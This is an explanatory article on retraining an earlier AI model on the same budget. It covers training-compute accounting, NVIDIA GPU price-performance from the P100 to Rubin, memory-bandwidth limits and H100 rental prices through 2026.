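# Retraining an earlier AI model on the same budget: GPU price-performance, fixable inefficiencies and the capability gained

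## What a second training run can change

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, using thousands of processors, often NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), to adjust the model over several weeks until its predictions improve. Training a large model costs millions of dollars, so developers rarely repeat it. Same-budget retraining means spending that money again, some years later, on a successor to the earlier model. By then a dollar may buy more arithmetic, engineers have learnt to use more of the processors' capacity, and researchers know of better designs and better data. People began debating how much those gains would improve a model soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

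A second training run could have fixed a data problem in GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder et al., 2020) describes a filtering bug that left passages from some test sets in the training text. The researchers found the bug too late, and training the model again would have cost too much.

### What the processors do

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the GPUs take a batch of tokens and compute the model's prediction of every next token (the forward pass). The average error of those predictions is the loss. The GPUs then work back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and an update rule, the optimiser, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. GPT-3 was trained this way on 300 billion tokens.

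Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition. One such step on one pair of numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, while FLOP/s is a rate. Brown and colleagues derive the usual rule for the total. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice that, because it needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Hence:

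> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Brown and colleagues estimate that attention is typically under 10% of the total. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run models, adds 12 × layers × attention heads × head size × sequence length for each token to account for it, so the error from leaving attention out grows with sequence length.

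A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only the parameters active for that token count in the rule for estimating training compute. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 23.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between ten and eleven times GPT-3's total.

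How fast a GPU can train a model depends first on its peak performance, the theoretical maximum FLOP/s it can reach in a given number format. The format sets how many bits store each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16 and BF16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but makes each number less precise. Price-performance is peak performance per dollar, usually per dollar of purchase price.

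No training run sustains the chips' peak speed. When moving data between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units takes longer than the arithmetic, the units sit idle. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a GPU in this state can still look busy on a monitoring screen. Engineers therefore prefer to measure model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the FLOP per second that the model's own arithmetic requires, divided by the combined peak of all the chips in use. In practice, MFU can't reach 100%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) on NVIDIA's H100, or 56% of the chip's 989 TFLOP/s peak. The study cites an estimate that the H100 can reach at most about 794.5 TFLOP/s in practice, and the run achieved 70% of that. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit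 arithmetic roughly doubles the peak used to calculate MFU, so a team's MFU can fall even as its training speeds up.

Training runs also lose time to failures. When a chip fails, the run stops and engineers restart it from the last saved copy of the model, losing any progress made since. Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time that produces lasting progress. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) gives a goodput of 97% for its largest training job, up from 85%.

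### From a budget to effective compute

The standard estimate of training compute, as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it out, multiplies training time, number of chips, peak FLOP/s and utilisation, with 30% as a reasonable default for the last. For a question about money it is easier to start from GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour), since a budget divided by an hourly price gives them directly. With goodput and the recipe added, the accounting becomes:

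> effective compute = (budget ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × goodput × compute multiplier

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The factors before the last one together give the number of FLOP. The last factor covers the recipe, which is everything about a run except the hardware: architecture, model size, data, optimiser and schedule.

Suppose a new chip has four times the peak throughput of an old one and rents for twice as much per hour. At peak throughput, each operation then costs half as much. If utilisation also rises from 30% to 40% and the new training recipe has a compute multiplier of 3, the same budget yields 2 × 1.33 × 3, or 8 times the effective compute.

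The compute multiplier is the least tangible of these quantities, and Reflection AI's procedure shows how a developer can measure one. The company trained a series of models with its old recipe, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve to their losses:

> L = a·Cᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. The team then trained with one change to the recipe and used the curve to find how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. The multiplier is that amount divided by the compute the new recipe used. Reflection AI disregarded changes of less than 5%, which chance differences between runs could produce.

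The method has two weaknesses. Reflection AI fits a separate curve for each set of test text, so the same change can have different multipliers for, say, code and web pages. And as the new loss gets close to c, the compute that the old recipe would need approaches infinity, so a very large multiplier may depend heavily on the estimate of c.

### GPT-3's numbers, and the lost time

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) reports that training GPT-3 took 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips 14.8 days, or 3.55 million GPU-hours, and used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. At their peak rate of 125 TFLOP/s, the chips would have done 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The model took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 20%. GPT-3's own recipe is the baseline, so its multiplier is 1 and its effective compute equals the FLOP spent.

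OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that the V100s ran GPT-3 at 24.6 TFLOP/s, which is 20% of their 125 TFLOP/s peak, so this calculation is not an independent check on the 20%. The chip count comes from an NVIDIA press release, and the 14.8 days is how long 10,000 chips would need at that speed. A wrong chip count would not change the GPU-hours, since half as many chips would have taken twice as long. But if downtime from failures took up a tenth of the elapsed time, the real run used about a tenth more GPU-hours than calculated, and these figures would not show the difference.

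Beam's figures include the lost time, and they show how easily it can be counted twice. Its pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Reflection AI reports 77% goodput and 21% utilisation when the run was steady, or 18% averaged over all executed steps, including the slow stretches after restarts. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%.

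One can also work from the totals: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, divided by what the chips could have done in 21.9 days at their peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, comes to about 13%. The two results differ a little because the published averages are rounded and cover somewhat different stretches of the run. What matters is that the 13% already contains the lost time. Anyone who multiplies it by goodput again arrives at 10% and understates the run by nearly a quarter. **Where utilisation comes from a whole run's totals, goodput in the identity has to be 1.**

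Beam took 3.2 million GPU-hours on GB300s, slightly fewer than GPT-3 took on V100s. Each GB300-hour delivered about 12 times as much useful arithmetic as a V100-hour. The GB300's peak is 18 times higher, and lower utilisation and lost time account for the difference. GPT-3's figure leaves out any downtime, so 12 may be a little low. The gain per dollar also depends on what each GPU-hour cost.

### Four repeats that go by one name

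"Retraining" can refer to at least four exercises, and a result from one of them says little about the others.

| Repeat | Held fixed | What changes | Can it add capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper copy | The model's performance | The cost falls | No |
| Larger run, old recipe | Money and recipe | More FLOP | Yes |
| Same FLOP, new recipe | Training compute | The recipe | Yes |
| Full same-budget retraining | Money | Hardware, engineering and recipe | Yes |

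GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Such a copy is designed only to match the earlier model, but its price indicates how much of the original budget would be left over for a better one.

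A developer could instead spend the whole of the old budget on a larger run with the old recipe. OpenAI's original work on GPT-3 gives some idea of what to expect. It trained eight sizes of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens, and Brown and colleagues found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. Buying more FLOP without changing anything else moves the developer further along such a curve but leaves any flaws in the recipe in place.

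Two DeepMind models come close to isolating the effect of a new recipe at the same compute. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Gopher with 280 billion parameters, 325 billion tokens and 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, and Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, 1.34 trillion tokens and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla was the stronger model, and the 3% difference in compute can hardly explain that.

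Full same-budget retraining should gain the most, because the factors multiply. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the finished model doesn't reveal which factor produced the gain. Improving one factor can also make another worse. Patterson and colleagues compare the Evolved Transformer, a translation model found by automated search, with the older design it improved on. The new design needed 1.6 times fewer FLOP for slightly higher accuracy, but training was only 1.1 to 1.3 times faster, so the chips performed fewer FLOP per second. Multiplying the best published figure for each factor will therefore tend to overstate the total gain.

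The budget here covers the final run, which produces the released model. Patterson and colleagues note that developers often need many attempts before that run. A second run benefits from research that somebody has already paid for, and the identity does not include the cost of that research.

### Who gains: the access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues describe the same change from the spender's perspective, as two conversions. Hardware price-performance converts an investment i into a number of operations, b = f_h(i), and algorithmic efficiency converts those operations into performance, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). In the identity above, price, peak, utilisation and goodput together correspond to f_h, and the compute multiplier tracks improvements in f_a.

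When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less and more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvement also gives each actor more performance for its existing budget, which is the performance effect. The cheaper copy is an example of the access effect, while the other three repeats are attempts to get more performance from the same budget.

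The two effects happen at the same time, so wider access does not necessarily close the gap between rich and poor developers. In the paper's illustration, a large investor first trains a model with a new capability, then a mid-sized company does, and eventually an individual can afford to as well. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond that capability. Fields where performance has a ceiling are an exception. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them little since. In such fields, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades.

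Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, a direct measure such as loss, from capability, the problems that a model can solve in the real world. Performance improves continuously, whereas capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Effective compute is therefore a better guide to the second model's loss than to what people could do with the model.

Their basic model holds each actor's spending constant, as same-budget retraining does, but developers' actual spending has not stayed constant. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3, so comparing the two mixes the performance effect with the effect of a budget perhaps twenty times larger.

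## How much computing a dollar of NVIDIA hardware buys

NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs now perform far more arithmetic per dollar, even though each one costs much more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compares the GB300, which went on sale in 2025, with the P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, but Epoch AI estimates that it has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. A developer retraining an old model might not be able to use all of that gain, because part of it is available only in the newest number formats.

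### Seven chips, from P100 to Rubin

The P100 was the first NVIDIA chip to handle FP16 in hardware and the first with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor. The V100 added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The A100's tensor cores added a faster way to multiply matrices that contain many zeros, and the H100 added FP8. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon (dies) into one GPU and adds FP4. The B300 is a revision of the B200 with faster FP4. The GB200 and GB300 combine these Blackwell-generation GPUs with an NVIDIA CPU. The Rubin generation began shipping in 2026.

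| Chip | Launch | Price per GPU | FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | about $8,000 in 2025 dollars | 19 | 0.73 | 300 |
| V100 | 2017 | – | 125 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | about $12,000 in 2023 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | $30,000 in 2023, $26,000 in 2025 | 989 | 3.35 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | about $35,000 | 2,250 | 8 | 1,000 |
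| B300 | 2025 | $40,000–50,000 | 2,250 | 8 | 1,100 |
| Rubin | 2026 | about $55,000 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 2,300 |

The prices are much less certain than the figures in the other columns. NVIDIA usually announces no retail price for these chips, and large customers negotiate their own, which is why the V100 has a dash. The H100 prices are Epoch AI's estimates, and the prices for the P100, A100 and B200 follow approximately from Epoch AI's ratios of performance to price. The B300 range comes from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an analysis on an investment firm's website, and covers the GPU module without the server. Rubin's price is an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley.

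The table's peak, bandwidth and power values are ratings for the server versions, except Rubin's 2,300 watts, which is an unofficial figure from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. NVIDIA originally announced 1,800 watts for Rubin.

A new GPU generation does not guarantee a large gain in performance per dollar. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak FP16 performance, but in early 2023 it cost about 2.5 times as much. Epoch AI measures peak performance per dollar on a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. In the first quarter of 2023, the A100 scored 0.63 and the H100 0.80, so buyers who moved to the H100 got only 1.27 times as much performance per dollar.

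The B300 has the same peak FP16 throughput as the B200 but a higher price. Nearly all the improvement is in FP4, where the B300 reaches 14,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 4,500 in FP8. That is a factor of 3.1 instead of the usual 2.

This affects Epoch AI's 37-fold figure. Its measure of performance multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so an FP4 operation counts for a quarter of an FP16 one. In FP16, the GB300 scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 (in trillions of bit-operations per second) and the P100 scores 19 × 16 = 304, a 118-fold increase. The increase reaches 200-fold only if the GB300 is rated in FP4. For a developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic, the gain per dollar since the P100 is 118 ÷ 5.5, or about 21 times.

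### How fast price-performance has grown

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), from a group at MIT, provides the longest consistent record, with specifications for 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time. If the slope is β, the quantity grows by a factor of e^β each year and doubles every ln 2 ÷ β years.

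FP16 performance grew by 62.3% a year and launch prices by 14.8%. FP16 performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years. The per-dollar figure is based on fewer chips than the others because no usable price was found for about a third of the chips.

Each year's best chip improved faster than the rest, with FP16 performance rising 68.7% a year. Its price also rose faster, by 22.7% a year, so performance per dollar improved slightly more slowly for the best chips than across all datacenter GPUs.

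Epoch AI's 2026 series answers a different question. It covers the chips that customers bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and weights each chip by the money spent on it:

> performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was uneven, at 6% a year until the middle of 2024 and roughly 100% a year after that, as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Spending on the H100 and the closely related H200 fell from $19.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion a year later, when the GB200 and GB300 accounted for almost four-fifths of the spending Epoch AI counts. The average dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of the two and three-quarter years as at the start, which is equivalent to steady growth of 40% a year.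 The difference from 49% shows how much a trend fitted to so few quarters depends on the fitting method.

Earlier studies found slower progress. In 2022 Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021, and found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For 26 models commonly used in machine learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval around that figure (1.54 to 3.13 years) is too wide to show a real difference. Estimates before 2022 ranged from 5 to 15 years for a tenfold improvement. Epoch AI studied the question again in 2023 and 2024, using a sample of about 170 devices. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it found that performance per dollar grew 30% a year in both FP16 and FP32.

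| Study | Chips | Years | Format | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, three makers | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% a year |
| Epoch AI, 2023–24 | about 170 devices | – | FP16 and FP32 | 30% a year |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 | 41% a year |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% a year |

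Much of the spread comes from the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues find 41% a year in FP16 but 31% in FP32, close to the older results. The estimates also differ in how they treat tensor cores. The MIT group uses the tensor-core speed for every chip that has tensor cores, reasoning that tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for the same silicon, whereas Epoch AI analysed the two separately in its 2023 and 2024 studies. Nearly all the arithmetic in training a language model runs on tensor cores, so the MIT group's pooled figure suits a retraining better.

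The samples also differ. A large sample includes chips that few AI developers use, and the 2022 study counted a little-known graphics card as much as the V100. Weighting by spending removes that problem but adds Google's and Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI prices those at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, without the margin that NVIDIA's customers pay. So Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the scale where the GB300 scores 2.33, but no outside buyer could have bought it at that price.

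Inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI's 49% is in constant dollars, and without the adjustment it would be 45%. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts a similar series with the US consumer price index, which reflects what else the money could have bought. The unadjusted rate applies if "the same budget" means the same number of dollars, such as $10 million then and $10 million now. Del Sozzo and colleagues report launch prices without adjustment, so their 41% needs no conversion.

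For a gap of five years or more, 41% a year is a reasonable guide to the growth in FP16 training compute per dollar on purchased NVIDIA chips. Over one or two years, an annual rate isn't much use because the result depends on whether a new generation of chips arrived in between.

### Huang's law and the sources of the gain

NVIDIA claims much faster progress. Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, originally held that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. At a trade show in 2024, NVIDIA presented a version with a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the first number is in FP16 and the second is in FP4 with sparsity, the shortcut for matrices with many zeros. The comparison also uses only five chips or generations. It implies growth of 138% a year, while the fastest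 growth the MIT group found on any measure was 73% a year, for FP16 with sparsity.

The published ratings are enough to take the 1,000-fold gain apart:

> 20,000 ÷ 19 ≈ 6.6 × 20 × 4 × 2

The 6.6-fold gain from the P100 to the V100 in FP16 came mostly from tensor cores. An ordinary core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In one cycle, each of the first tensor cores could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Language models' computation is mostly matrix multiplication, so they could use almost all of this added speed.

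The factor of 20 is the growth in FP16 performance from the V100 to the B200. Putting two dies in one GPU accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 10 comes from denser manufacturing, larger tensor cores, higher clock speeds and a power budget that rose from 300 to 1,000 watts. Public specifications don't show how much each contributed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that separating them would require details of chip layout that manufacturers rarely share. Tensor cores took some of their space from circuits for FP64, a high-precision format that scientific simulations need but AI training doesn't. Among each year's best chips, FP64 performance peaked with the H100.

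The factor of 4 comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It helps a developer only if the model still trains well at such low precision. The final factor of 2 comes from sparsity, which works only if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The matrices in an ordinary training run do not meet that condition, so retraining usually gains nothing from this factor.

Together the last two factors account for an eightfold improvement, so without them the 1,000-fold gain over eight years falls to about 130-fold. Huang's law also doesn't account for price. A B200 cost more than four times as much as a P100 after adjusting for inflation, so FP16 performance per dollar improved about 30-fold.

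Several of these steps could happen only once. NVIDIA cannot introduce tensor cores a second time, and little FP64 circuitry remains to give up. Precision also has little room left to fall, because two more halvings would take FP4 to a single bit, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking. NVIDIA can keep adding dies, but each one uses more silicon and power, so it improves a GPU's speed more than its price-performance. NVIDIA did not add dies with Rubin. Lockwood points out in published notes on the chip that Blackwell and Rubin GPUs both consist of two dies, each about as large as chip-making equipment can pattern in one exposure.

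The remaining sources of improvement, better manufacturing and circuit design, still raise performance. Rubin has 1.8 times the B300's FP16 peak with the same number of dies. But Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they measured will continue. A forecast that extends 41% a year into the 2030s assumes that new one-off gains will replace the ones NVIDIA has already used.

### Memory bandwidth as a limit

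Peak FLOP/s has also grown faster than memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 performance grew by 62.3% a year and memory bandwidth by 22.6%. Bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year because chips with HBM are expensive. Compounded over ten years, the per-dollar growth rates give about 30 times as much FP16 performance but only about twice as much bandwidth.

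Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches to run at that speed. This number was about 26 for the P100 in FP16 and is about 295 for the H100.

Large matrix multiplications can meet that requirement. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. In FP16 each number occupies 2 bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, or n/3 operations per byte. An H100 therefore needs matrices at least about 900 numbers wide, and those in large language models are usually several thousand wide. Other parts of training perform far fewer operations per byte. To update each parameter, for instance, the optimiser reads several numbers and performs only a handful of operations on them. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of those parts, so faster tensor cores don't speed them up.

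Suppose a run takes 100 hours on an old chip, 80 of them limited by arithmetic and 20 by memory bandwidth. A new chip has four times the peak arithmetic speed and twice the bandwidth. The arithmetic now takes 20 hours and the memory-bound work 10, so the run takes 30 hours and is 3.3 times as fast, rather than 4. Utilisation falls by a sixth, even though the engineering is no worse. Multiplying the new chip's price-performance by the utilisation achieved on the old one would therefore overestimate the gain.

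Smaller number formats reduce the load on memory as well as on arithmetic, because each number takes fewer bytes to move. Rubin also partly closes the gap between arithmetic and memory speed in 16-bit work, where it needs about 210 operations per byte, against 280 for the B300. According to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*, NVIDIA aimed for 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and scaled that back towards 20 after memory makers struggled to reach the target. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s.

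### What Rubin costs and what it adds

NVIDIA sells Rubin mainly in racks of 72 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimates of $55,000 per GPU and about $7.8 million per rack, compared with about $4 million for a rack of GB300s. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* breaks down the same estimates and puts the rise in GPU cost at 57%, which implies about $35,000 for the Blackwell GPU. Given these price rises and the chips' peak ratings, the gain in computing per dollar depends on the number format.

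| Format | B300 peak (TFLOP/s) | Rubin peak (TFLOP/s) | Gain in peak | Gain per dollar of GPU | Gain per dollar of rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2,250 | 4,000 | 1.8× | 1.1× | 0.9× |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 17,500 | 3.9× | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| FP4 | 14,000 | 35,000 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

A team that still trains in 16-bit arithmetic gets almost no more computing per dollar from Rubin than from the B300, and at Morgan Stanley's rack prices it would get slightly less. In FP8, Rubin provides two to two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the B300.

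The rack column is the less certain of the two. Data Gravity reviewed purchase orders for GB300 racks in August 2026 and found a price of just under $5 million for small orders. If GB300 racks cost that much, Rubin's rack premium falls to 57%, the same as its GPU premium, and the gains per dollar are the same for racks as for GPUs. A $5 million rack works out to about $69,000 per GPU. The GPU module accounts for roughly two-thirds of that, and the chip's price leaves out the rest.

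NVIDIA projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 needs. The projection is for a model of 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. If it holds, and a Rubin GPU costs 57% more, each dollar would buy about 2.5 times as much training, in line with the FP8 row.

The choice of number format matters more over longer intervals. A Rubin GPU at $55,000 offers 2.8 times as much FP16 performance per dollar as an A100 bought for about $12,000 in 2023. The A100 has no FP8 mode, so a developer who can move the model from FP16 on the A100 to FP8 on the Rubin would get about 12 times as much performance per dollar.

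These ratios may already be a little generous, because prices rose during 2026, mainly because of memory. Mujtaba reports that the cost of memory per rack rose 435% between Blackwell and Rubin, to about $2 million, reflecting both more memory and higher prices per gigabyte. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions" in the memory market. NVIDIA had already raised some of its own prices. According to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%*, server makers have told large customers to expect increases, in many cases of more than 15%, on Rubin and Blackwell systems shipped from early 2027.

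A 15% price increase with no change in the chip means 13% fewer operations per dollar. At the long-run improvement rate of 41% a year, that cancels about five months of progress. It would not reverse the trend by itself, but a buyer in 2027 will pay more per operation on a given chip, and rents for older chips have been rising too.

NVIDIA is absorbing part of the extra cost. The first production shipments of Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), and the company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter. With margins that high, price-performance could improve without any technical progress. At a 75% gross margin, production accounts for a quarter of the price. If competition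 pushed the margin down to 50%, the same chip would sell for half as much, a gain per dollar equal to two years of the long-run trend.

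## What a training run pays for its computing

A training run uses a GPU for only weeks of the years it works, so an owner pricing the run has to spread the purchase price over the chip's working life and add the cost of everything around the chip. A developer who rents pays a cloud company by the hour, at a price that depends on both these costs and demand for the chip. In 2026, demand affected rental prices more than cost did, and chips that clouds had installed years earlier became more expensive to rent.

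### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

The owner's sum, for each hour that a customer pays for, is:

> cost per rented hour = (hardware ÷ hours of life + premises and staff) ÷ share of hours rented + electricity

Dividing the result by (1 − margin) gives the rent the cloud has to charge.

A server with eight H100 GPUs cost $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). At $280,000, that is $35,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. A large run also needs fast links between servers. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, breaks down the cost of four large models, and the shares imply that the network adds about 24% to the cost of chips and servers. That brings the hardware cost to $43,400 per GPU.

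Over five years, or 43,800 hours, the hardware costs $0.99 an hour. The remaining inputs are round assumptions. If each GPU, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $0.11 an hour. The building, repairs and staff add another $0.20, for a total of $1.30 if the GPU is never idle. If customers rent it only 80% of the time, the cost per rented hour rises to $1.60, because those hours must also cover the cost of the idle ones. A 25% margin, out of which the cloud provider also pays interest on its loans, brings the rent to $2.13.

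Electricity hardly affects the answer: doubling its price adds 11 cents. The assumed working life matters far more.

| Working life | Hardware per hour | Cost per rented hour | Rent at a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.65 | $2.43 | $3.24 |
| 4 years | $1.24 | $1.91 | $2.55 |
| 5 years | $0.99 | $1.60 | $2.13 |
| 6 years | $0.83 | $1.39 | $1.86 |

Investors have argued since 2025 about the working life of these chips. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) draws a comparison with Bitcoin miners, who wrote off their machines in equal instalments over five years, although one estimate put the machines' economic life at 16 months. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of also writing off their chips too slowly and so overstating their profits.

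Rental contracts have since suggested that H100s stay useful for longer than the pessimists expected. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, some for terms running to 2028. An H100 installed in 2023 would then still be earning rent in its sixth calendar year, which supports a life of five years or more for this chip in this market. This is much weaker evidence about chips bought at 2026 prices, because a shortage can keep old hardware in use for longer, and that hardware may be retired sooner once the shortage ends.

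### The H100's rent, 2023 to early 2026

How far the rental price of an H100 fell after 2023 depends on who was renting. Barkr (2026), which publishes an index of second-hand GPU prices, puts the peak near $8 an hour in early 2024 and the decline from it at 60 to 70%. Few developers can have paid the peak price for large training runs, because most rental volume goes through privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, which were much cheaper all along.

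SemiAnalysis publishes both kinds of price. Its composite index, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines market prices from many providers and gives most weight to the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The contract prices come from a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, and the ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
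|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

From late 2023 to October 2025 the index fell by 57% and the middle of the contract range by 43%. Contract rents then rose almost 40% by March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the index barely moved. SemiAnalysis explains that providers set a fixed price for on-demand capacity, which customers can rent by the hour without commitment, and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, the machines sell out before the price goes up. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, so developers couldn't rent them at the posted price.

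A one-year contract also shifts the cost of idle time from the cloud to the customer. The cloud's cost is then nearer $1.30 than $1.60, so on the five-year assumptions above, the October 2025 rent left a margin of about 24%, and the March rent about 45%. A developer who signs for a year and uses half the hours pays twice the contract rate for each hour used. The contract price is therefore a good deal for a single run of a few weeks only if the developer has other work for the GPUs or can sublet them. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters subletting theirs.

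SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal to higher demand and tighter supply. Companies wanted more GPUs to run finished models, especially coding agents and image and video generators. At the same time, memory prices rose steeply and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, so some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Most of this demand is not for training, but developers training models compete for the same chips.

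A $10 million retraining budget would have bought 5.9 million H100-hours at the October 2025 contract rate and 4.2 million at the middle of the April 2026 range. That 29% loss cancels a full year of the long-run improvement in FP16 performance per dollar of purchase price.

### Several indices for one market

Rents kept rising after April, though the indices differ on how much. Most of the figures in the press come from two young companies, Silicon Data and Ornn, which each publish an index. Silicon Data combines about 100 sources into an hourly index. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* points out that Ornn also earns money by finding GPU capacity for startups. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals as well. Ornn and SemiAnalysis therefore do business in the market they measure, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong.

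Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 at the start of August, according to Silicon Data figures reported in Taiwan by 聯合新聞網 in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Over the same months, the price of the newer B200 rose from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80, an increase of less than 20%, compared with roughly 50% for the H100.

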